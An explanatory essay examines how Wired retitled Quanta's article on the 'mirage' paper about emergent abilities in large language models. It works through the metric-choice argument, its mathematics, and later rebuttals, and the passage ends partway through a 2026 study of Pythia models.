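# How Wired Retitled Quanta's Article on Emergent Abilities as "Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage"

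## The article, its two titles and what "emergent" means

In February 2024, the online science magazine Quanta Magazine published an article by the science journalist Stephen Ornes titled "How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?" Wired, the American technology magazine, republished it that year as "Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage." The article covers a paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, researchers at Stanford University. Other researchers had reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. The Stanford researchers argued that such jumps can come from the way people score the models.

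Quanta's title is a question about how fast large language models learn unexpected skills, which implies that they do learn them. Wired's title is a claim that the models' emergent abilities don't exist. The meaning of that claim depends on the word "emergent", which researchers use in several senses.

### Size, scores and BIG-bench

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, which it processes in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a digit. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of writing, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Ornes gives 1.5 billion for GPT-2, an early model from the company OpenAI, and a reported 1.75 trillion for GPT-4. Researchers also measure size by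 the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The two measures tend to rise together, and "scale" can mean either.

Researchers test what a model can do by giving it a task and scoring its answers. The scoring rule is called a metric. Exact string match is a strict metric that gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Other metrics give partial credit.

In 2022, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks into the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench. Larger models did steadily better than smaller ones on most of the tasks, but on others the scores stayed near zero through a range of model sizes and then jumped. The BIG-bench researchers called this "breakthrough" behavior, and others compared it to water freezing. Quanta had covered the phenomenon before, in *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023).

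### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularized the word "emergent" in this field with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They took the general idea, that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They called a language model's ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay at the level of random guessing (a quarter right on four-option questions, almost none on sums) up to a threshold, then rise well above that level.

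Their first example is arithmetic, tested with a BIG-bench task that covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero while training computation grew by several powers of ten. Then the scores rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA.

"Rose sharply above random" is a weaker statement than "learned to add". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores on three-digit addition alone for three sizes of an unnamed model: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If GPT-3 followed anything like that path, the 13-billion version was still wrong more than nine times in ten. The list has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so these scores alone can't show whether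 the rise in between was sudden or gradual.

The threshold for a given task can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, at 137 and 175 billion parameters, did about as well as chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, did better. They suggested better training data and design differences as possible reasons. The claim that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack is therefore safest when limited to one family of models trained in much the same way.

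The paper's best illustration of unpredictability is a test called Word in Context, which checks whether a model understands a word's meaning in a given sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers thought the design or training method might be to blame and proposed trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the suggested changes. GPT-3's developers had not guessed from its results that a larger model of the same kind would be enough.

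*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, points out that the short definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although both are central to the rest of the paper it comes from. Taken literally, the definition would cover a skill that grew by tiny steps. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five but didn't acquire them on any single day.

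In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo cited the 2022 definition, then specified that they were disputing "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs as a function of model scale". An ability that appears gradually, absent in small models and present in large ones, is emergent under a literal reading of the 2022 definition but not under their wording.

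"Emergent" has other meanings too. CSET notes that in the older sense, from the study of complex systems, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because nobody programs its skills into it by hand. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where a system reorganizes itself so that a simpler description is enough to predict it, as the laws of fluids work without tracking single molecules. They don't require the change to be abrupt. When asked to define emergence in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda called it "a good and hard question to answer cleanly".

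The 2022 definition is nevertheless still in use. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the subject with their definition and then describes the suddenness as contested.

### Three readings of Wired's title

With these meanings in hand, a reader can take "Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage" in at least three ways:

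- Large models have no abilities that small ones lack. The apparent new skills are an illusion.
- The skills are real but the jumps are not. A model's grasp of addition improves bit by bit as it grows, and only the score leaps.
- The jumps are not unpredictable. The score may leap, but someone with the right measurements of smaller models could have said roughly where.

Calling an ability sudden is a different claim from calling it unpredictable, though the two are easy to confuse and the Stanford researchers dispute them together. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature. A share price can drift for a year without a jump and still end up where no one expected.

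Ornes writes that "no one is disputing" that sufficiently large models complete tasks that smaller ones can't, including tasks they weren't trained for. He adds that the Stanford researchers accept that models become more effective with scale, and think the added complexity should help with harder and more varied problems. Wired's title therefore contradicts the article if "emergent" has its literal 2022 definition, the one a newcomer is most likely to find. Under the Stanford definition, the title is close to what the researchers proposed, but omits their qualifications.

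I think that a general reader who has met neither definition is likeliest to land on the denial of new abilities.

### The article from beginning to end

Ornes begins with BIG-bench and the 2022 work on emergence, then turns to the Stanford paper. According to his summary of its thesis, the sudden appearance of the abilities is "just a consequence of the way researchers measure" performance. Koyejo, the paper's senior author, says, "The transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for." His next remark is milder than Ornes's paraphrase. He attributes strong claims of emergence as much to the choice of measurement as to what the models are doing.

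Ornes describes the growth of the models and says that no one disputes their new abilities. He then explains that smooth progress can look jagged because of the metric or because the test has too few questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right, for example, will usually score zero on a test of a hundred.

Ornes uses the example of addition, writing that GPT-3's ability changed "as if with the flip of a switch" at 13 billion parameters, which is more dramatic than the scores above support. The Stanford researchers objected that the test accepted only perfect answers. If the problem is 100 plus 278, a model that answers 376 and one that answers −9.34 both get zero, though the first is off by only two. Koyejo and his students therefore looked at how well the models predicted the first digit, then the second, then the third. (Ornes calls this the same task, but the addition problems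 in the Stanford experiments used four-digit numbers.) With partial credit, the answers got steadily closer to correct as the parameter count rose. Ornes writes that this suggests the ability to add is not emergent, and here he explains "emergent" as a sudden, unpredictable jump. Near the top of the article he had explained it as behavior that appears only once a system is complex enough. He does not mention that the meaning has narrowed from something like the 2022 definition to the Stanford one.

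The objections follow, and they take up much of what remains of the article.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she says. This is a good objection, and it is stronger because, as CSET points out, the Stanford researchers developed their smoother measures for tasks on which others had already found jumps. Explaining a known jump is easier than forecasting the next one. But even if Li is right, the underlying improvement in addition could still have been gradual.

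Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper and by then at OpenAI, defends the strict metric. He has argued that the earlier reports were sound because, for something like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. To someone who needs 378, an answer of 376 is wrong. On this view, the jump in exact answers is a real jump in what people care about, even if the wrong answers were getting steadily closer. Wei's argument against the Stanford paper is stronger when the aim is to decide whether to rely on a model's sums, but partial credit is more useful for understanding how the model got there, because it records progress that the strict metric scores as zero. Wei grants that the criticism deserves discussion, but writes on his website, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that it does not "convincingly debunk" emergence.

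Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, praises the way the paper breaks multistep tasks into their components, but he says, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." According to him, discontinuities still appear in the research literature when a task needs only one step, or when the metric is continuous, meaning that it moves in small amounts instead of flipping from 0 to 1. The Stanford explanation should explain the least in those cases. Tamkin names no example in Ornes's article, so readers can't check his judgment there.

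Tamkin's sentence contradicts Wired's title unless the title means "some emergent abilities", and it has no word that limits it that way. Tamkin was responding to the Stanford paper, not to Wired's wording, and he warned against extending the paper's result to every jump.

The last critic is Xia "Ben" Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University. Ornes introduces him by saying that even if measurement explains away emergence in current models, it probably won't do so for larger and more complicated ones. Hu expects that future models will "borrow knowledge from other tasks and other models", but the article gives no evidence for this forecast beyond his word. Tamkin then ends the article by calling for a science of prediction, so that the next generation of models doesn't surprise researchers. This ending suggests that the article had not established that the earlier surprises were unreal.

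### Where the word "mirage" comes from

Still, Wired's title has a basis in the article's text. The Stanford researchers used "mirage" in their paper's title, followed by a question mark. Ornes writes that the three "cast emergence as a 'mirage'", and he ends his account of their experiments with their finding that "with a different measuring stick, emergence vanishes". The objections come next, and anyone who stopped reading before them could have written Wired's title in good faith.

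According to Quanta's subheading, a new study suggests that the so-called emergent abilities "develop gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them". Both "suggests" and the last clause matter, because the Stanford argument is about what happens to a particular set of scores when someone swaps one metric for another. Wired's title gives the conclusion without that condition or any sign that this is one group's argument.

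An outlet could republish the article without changing Quanta's title. The science magazine Nautilus ran it on March 8, 2024, as *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, with the same subheading and a credit to Quanta.

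## How a choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden

The Stanford argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and which Ornes's article doesn't mention. Schaeffer and colleagues cite many earlier experiments in which loss fell steadily as developers gave a network more parameters, training data or computation. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A little algebra is enough to explain how test scores can stay flat and then shoot up as models grow, even while loss falls steadily.

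### From loss to score

For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm. This means p = e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly toward 1 as the loss falls toward zero. As an example, the researchers set the loss equal to (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative exponent, so bigger models have lower loss. They add that the argument doesn't depend on this formula.

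Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long. Exact string match gives credit only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L.

Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to turn a model's output into the right answer, so lower is better. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its average distance on an answer of L tokens is about L(1 − p). The real figure is a little higher because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens.

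For answers of five tokens, the two metrics give these scores:

| Chance p of getting one token right | Loss per token | Exact string match, p^5 | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The steps from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9 are equally large, and each removes one error from the average answer. But the first raises the exact-match score by 14 percentage points and the second by 42. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might think the model had suddenly improved between 0.7 and 0.9.

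In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps get close to a meter.

Under the researchers' power law, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve for five-token answers has the same shape as the curve for one token but sits further to the right. If α is −1, for example, a model needs five times as many parameters to do as well on five-token answers as a smaller one does on single tokens. Longer answers therefore look more "emergent" mainly because more of the flat early stretch falls within the range of sizes that people test. How steeply the score then rises depends on how fast the loss falls. With α at −1, going from 1% to 80% takes roughly a twentyfold increase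 in size, which can look like a leap if nobody tested the sizes in between.

Miranda told AIhub that he found the one-token case fascinating because the formula already produces sharp rises there. He expected longer answers to make matters "even worse". Under this formula, longer answers lengthen the flat stretch but don't make the rise steeper.

The Stanford explanation can be roughly checked against the three scores Krakauer and colleagues give for three-digit addition: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer were three independent digits, the chance of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per doubling of model size, the score for whole answers rose by about 6 points over the first interval and 19 over the second, while the per-digit chance rose by about 19 points and then 13, so it didn't accelerate.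 Three data points can't prove much, but these fit the explanation.

### Why a weak model can score zero

A test with 100 questions can't register any score between 0 and 1%. The Stanford researchers call this limit the test's resolution, and it affects exact match far more than partial credit.

A model that gets each token right a quarter of the time has a true exact-match score of about one in a thousand on five-token answers, so it will usually score zero on 100 questions. But those 100 answers contain 500 tokens, and the model should get about 125 of them right. Edit distance gives credit for those correct tokens, so it can detect the model's partial ability on the same test. Detecting it with exact match would take something like 10,000 questions, on which the model should produce about ten perfect answers.

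According to the Stanford researchers, three things can together fully explain an apparently sharp and unpredictable jump: a harsh metric, too few questions to measure small models, and too few large models on the graph. Wired's title and Quanta's subheading both leave out the shortage of large models. The thirteenfold gap in size between the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters is an example of this shortage.

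### Errors that come together

The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that errors on different tokens are not independent, and in an appendix that a constant error rate is "empirically false". They keep both simplifications because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

The first simplification, that errors are independent, matters more than the footnote suggests. If a model got either every digit of a sum right or every digit wrong, its exact-match score would be p however long the answer was, and the metric would not bend the curve. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes p^L to a naive assumption and replaces it with a formula that allows for correlated errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a similar objection about long texts. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1% per token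 would leave only 37% of 100-token passages free of mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the coherent multi-page texts that models write. The paper instead proposes giving a small number of key tokens a higher error rate than the rest.

Some digits of an answer are also harder to get right than others. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), two small open models learning multiplication got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%.

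Because of this unevenness, gradual improvement in a smooth metric is weak evidence that every part of a skill improved gradually. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of four digits of an answer right and a 10% chance on the fifth. Its exact-match score is about 8%, and its average edit distance is 1.1. If a slightly larger model has a 95% chance on each of the five digits, the exact-match score rises to 77%. The average edit distance falls by less than one token, to 0.25, even though performance on the fifth digit improved abruptly.

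The argument also needs the loss on the task itself to fall smoothly. The scaling laws describe average loss across all the test data, and loss on a particular kind of arithmetic problem could follow a different curve. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) note that the whole discussion depends on an underlying scaling law, and question whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. The basic derivation is still in use, though. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the same formula in different notation and also concludes that exact-match scoring can make smooth progress look like a threshold.

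### Arithmetic with GPT-3

The researchers first tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, including the versions trained to follow instructions. In March 2023, outsiders could query models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a new problem, either multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers or adding a pair of four-digit numbers.

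When the researchers scored four- and five-digit answers by exact match, performance on both tasks jumped sharply as the models got larger. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, and performance improved smoothly with size. This is the paper's most persuasive result, because the two graphs differ only in how the answers were scored.

Two further predictions held up. With enough additional test problems, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on exact match. As answers got longer, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically and edit distance increased roughly in proportion to length, as p^L and L(1 − p) imply. The geometric fall is also evidence against the extreme case in which all errors occur together.

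The experiment's weakness is that it included too few models to show whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually. The researchers had none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. The experiment does show that the evidence for a jump depended on the scoring rule, and that the same answers also fit gradual improvement.

The Stanford experiment differs from the three-digit example in Quanta Magazine in the model sizes tested as well as the length of the numbers. The Stanford team had no 13-billion-parameter model to query, so its experiment has no data at the size where Ornes places the sudden improvement. Wei also claims a jump for the longer sums, listing four- and five-digit addition in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* as emerging in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters.

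Quanta's comparison of 376 with −9.34 as answers to 100 plus 278 is also slightly misleading, because it suggests a metric that rewards numerical closeness. Token edit distance counts wrong tokens. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 score the same because each has one wrong digit, even though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. Some models also use one token for several digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) covers models whose vocabularies include numbers such as 147 as single tokens. For these models, a three-digit answer could be one token long, and edit distance would then give no partial credit.

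*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version scored 80.2% on three-digit addition but only 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. By 2025, the much smaller models in *Modular Arithmetic*, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got at least 98.5% of simple additions right, so size was not the only thing that determined whether a model could add.

### BIG-bench, and jumps made on purpose

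Two arithmetic tasks in one model family are limited evidence for a claim about emergent abilities in general. The researchers therefore turned to BIG-bench, which had published results for models they couldn't query. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models themselves should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mostly under harsh ones.

The researchers searched for candidates using an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. Performance values of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 give an emergence score of 4, while 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 give 80. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score is only suggestive, the researchers also checked cases that Wei had labeled by hand. These fell under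 4 metrics, and more than 92% of them fell under just two, exact string match and multiple choice grade.

The 92% figure depends partly on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The researchers partly address this by pointing out that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and that the jumps did not appear under the others.

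Multiple choice grade needs a different explanation from p^L because the model only has to pick an option. A model scores 1 if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% raises the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared gap between that probability and 1, so it falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20. If the probability passes 50% on many questions at a similar model size, the grade jumps while the Brier score changes gradually.

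The researchers tested this on Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. They picked the tasks on which LaMDA showed jumps under multiple choice grade and looked up its Brier scores on those tasks, where the jumps disappeared. This result extends the explanation beyond answers that consist of many steps.

In their last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately created jumps in computer vision, which they chose because, as far as they knew, no one had seen abrupt gains in ability there. One experiment used small networks that compress photographs and then reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten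 characters and handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right.

Miranda told AIhub that the plan was to switch from harsh metrics to soft ones with language models, and from soft to harsh with vision models. The vision results prove that a choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model. The evidence for that has to come from the GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

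Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric, but he doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks require a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. People also often can't break a task into predictable parts before someone has solved it, so although a smooth curve may exist, nobody knows in advance what to plot. Miranda responded to a related worry, that arithmetic is either right or wrong, by saying that schools give some credit to a student who forgets to carry a one. He would like researchers to design metrics that are close to what users want but less prone to sharp jumps.

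### What the researchers wrote and what Wired printed

Wired's title turns the question in the paper's title into a statement. But in their limitations section, the researchers write that nothing in the paper should lead readers to conclude that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities". They say their message is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". Wired's title leaves out "some", "previously claimed" and "appear". The researchers also note that they could not access several models with reported emergent abilities, including Google's PaLM.

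The researchers also leave room for two rival explanations, which a reader would not guess from Wired's title. One is that the scaling law itself has breaks, so that loss begins to fall faster beyond a certain model size. The researchers comment that "both explanations could be true", with some abilities appearing abruptly and others seeming to jump because of the metric. The other is that models learn skills in separate chunks, and a task becomes possible once a model has all the chunks it needs. They call this explanation "very interesting".

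But the same paper also makes much stronger claims. According to the abstract, emergent abilities appear because of the metric researchers choose, not because of any fundamental change in the models as they grow. The abstract limits this claim to a particular task and model family with fixed outputs, and it ends with the milder suggestion that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". The figure captions are less qualified. One begins, "Emergent abilities of large language models are created by the researcher's chosen metrics". In another, claimed abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes.

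The caption about "chosen metrics" is as unqualified as anything Wired printed, but it belongs to the figure that illustrates the mathematical model, with curves the researchers calculated from an assumed scaling law. Its last sentence makes the weaker claim that the metric *can* explain the observations without any need for fundamental changes in the models. The experiments support this weaker claim. They show that the choice of metric is a sufficient cause, but not that it was at work in every case, because the researchers tested only some of the cases.

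The paper's claim reached a large audience both with and without its hedge. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) named the paper one of two outstanding papers in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in a year with 13,300 submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote on a web page about the paper that emergent abilities "may be a mirage", but Schaeffer left out the "may be" when he spoke to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Miranda told AIhub that some work tends to be "overhyped" and that he hoped the paper would make people more skeptical of what they see reported.

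Specialists have simplified the finding too. In its slides, the Stanford reading group asks of emergent abilities, "Is this real?" and gives the paper's answer as "no". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the finding more fully, including the concession that some discontinuities could be genuine. Later research has made that concession important. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, attributes some of the reported jumps, but not all of them, to the choice of metric.

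## Which jumps survive a change of metric

Wired's title covers all emergent abilities, so if "mirage" means that the jumps come from the scoring, one well-documented jump under a smooth metric would make the title false as written. Ornes reports in Quanta Magazine that, according to other scientists, the Stanford work "doesn't fully dispel the notion of emergence". Some of the evidence for their view is older than the Stanford paper, and the strongest is from 2026.

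### What the 2022 paper conceded

The idea that scoring can create a jump predates 2023. Wei and colleagues had warned in their paper that exact string match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They added that the same could happen when a problem with many steps earns credit only for the final answer. But they thought this could only be part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. The Stanford researchers later responded by showing that multiple choice grade is a harsh metric too.

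Wei and colleagues also looked at loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, loss fell even while the small models scored at chance, so those models were improving in a way that the scores missed. This is a central premise of the Stanford argument against Wei and colleagues, who had published the finding themselves the year before.

However, two details of the same analysis favor real jumps. On the three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the loss started to fall faster at the scale where the score took off. The Stanford derivation assumes a loss curve without such bends. The evidence for the bend comes from few models, though, since only three versions of LaMDA had more than 10 billion parameters. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options at first moved together, and scores rose substantially only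 once the two separated. A model can therefore get better at predicting the text of the right answer without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues then rescored three written-answer tasks with every metric available for them in BIG-bench, including some that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. The Stanford researchers replied in an appendix that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are themselves sharp. BLEU combines the match rates for phrases of one, two, three and four words, and a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer contains no four-word phrase, so it can score zero. In the researchers' simulations, ROUGE fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose only from 5% to 10%. This is a good answer for BLEU and ROUGE, but the appendix has no similar analysis of BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge how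 close an answer is to the reference.

### Wei's reply

Wei responded to the "mirage" argument on his website in May 2023. He argues that the exact answer is often what matters, and that partial credit for arithmetic is arbitrary because nothing determines how much credit a near miss should get. He adds that researchers optimize for whatever a benchmark rewards, so it should reward what people want. The Stanford researchers partly agree, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether human judgment of answers has a threshold.

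Wei's evidence on sharpness comes from a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has "a large kink" that breaks the trend. A harsh metric can't explain the kink, because the Stanford argument starts from the premise that loss changes smoothly. On a modified arithmetic task, plotting loss instead of the score makes the curve slightly smoother.

Wei also points to tasks where scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. Exact-match scoring can't turn steady improvement on every token into a decline. Wei doubts that any change of metric would make these curves smooth or predictable.

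The Stanford researchers also suggest that some reported jumps may be due to chance. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000. That is still enough for a few curves to look like jumps by luck. Luck is a weaker explanation when two model families jump on the same task, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic.

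Wei grants that a smooth metric would be "very significant" if it allowed researchers to predict the score they care about. To do this, they would measure loss and accuracy in small models, predict the loss of a large one, and translate that prediction into accuracy. He had seen no substantial evidence that this worked for exact match or multiple choice. He says GPT-4's developers could predict its loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, whereas nobody could predict certain behaviors even from models trained with half.

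He also accepts that a jump might turn into a continuous rise if enough model sizes were plotted. But someone looking only at the flat part would still not know where the rise begins.

The Stanford researchers recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or much larger tests for anyone who prefers a harsh metric. The advice is sensible, but they didn't use either method to forecast the score of a larger model they hadn't tested.

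### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, made a more direct challenge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by pre-training loss, the average loss on the text they learn from, rather than by size. This loss depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less.

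They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to rise:

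- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams
- C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese
- GSM8K, a set of math word problems
- a Chinese translation of GSM8K

Because the Chinese datasets closely resemble the English ones, this is nearer to two independent cases than four.

Scores are flat until loss falls to the threshold of 2.2, then climb gradually. Du and colleagues plot scores against loss, which doesn't show how fast scores rise as models get bigger. Under the scaling law they use, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in model size, so a steep rise on their graph could be a slow one on a graph against model size.

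The result also weakens the link between emergence and size. Wei and colleagues had reported that models needed roughly 70 to 280 billion parameters to do substantially better than chance on MMLU. In the newer experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the threshold after training on enough text. Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining emergent abilities as those that models with lower pre-training loss have and models with higher loss lack.

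To test the Stanford explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability showed the same threshold as accuracy, but the Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2. They argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answers.

Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5 in their version of the formula, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. That is half the first model's score, but neither model has learned anything that connects the questions to their answers. Only a score below 0.75 is better than chance, and the tested models achieved that only after passing the threshold.

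The same reasoning casts doubt on the Stanford result for LaMDA, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated the chance level for the four tasks in the Stanford graphs and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. If they are right, the smaller models improved smoothly mostly by becoming less confidently wrong. But they had to guess how the Stanford researchers had scaled the Brier score. And if only one model beats chance, its score can't show whether the ability developed suddenly or gradually between the last two sizes.

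The bend on MMLU and C-Eval survives a change of metric, and the flat stretch before it does not show where it will come. GSM8K is weaker evidence, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which could hide earlier progress. Other developers can't simply look for a loss of 2.2, because losses are not directly comparable between models that differ in their training text or in how they divide text into tokens.

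### Why smooth metrics can still be hard to predict

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with six co-authors in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They asked why loss is easy to forecast when scores on multiple-choice tests are not. Their work is about predictability and doesn't settle whether any ability appears sharply.

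They followed the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a test score. It starts with the probability the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could write next. It then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, it computes either the Brier score or accuracy, which here means multiple choice grade.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result at each step of the scoring correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions started with a correlation above 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. After the rescaling, only about 40% did. Converting to the Brier score made little further difference, while converting to accuracy reduced the correlations again. The researchers found a similar pattern across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

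Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the whole 60%. Even a perfect forecast of the 40% therefore isn't enough to forecast whether the model answers correctly. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because shifts among the wrong options don't cancel out in the score.

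The follow-up significantly qualifies the 2023 paper, which presented the Brier score as a way to reveal "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement. It states that continuous metrics like the Brier score are "insufficient for recovering predictability". The follow-up shares three authors with the 2023 paper and explains why the scores of larger models remained hard to predict. It appeared in the same year that Wired called emergent abilities a mirage.

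The follow-up tested only models with at most 13 billion parameters, and a weak correlation on individual questions doesn't prove that forecasting is impossible. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. These probabilities tend to rise with the correct option's probability, but they can vary by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it.

### Jumps that depend on the starting point

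The clearest evidence of a sharp change under a smooth metric comes from small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten versions of each size. The versions differed in their random seed, which sets the parameters' initial values.

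The tasks were simple, each a single prompt with one correct next token. In one, the prompt contained a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Others included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people a sentence was about.

Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, although others of the same size did. All ten versions of the 160-million-parameter model learned it, as did all ten of the 410-million-parameter model. The successful models learned the task at different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps, out of a total of 143,000.

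Neither of the Stanford paper's main mechanisms can produce this leap, because the answer is one token long and its probability is a continuous measure.

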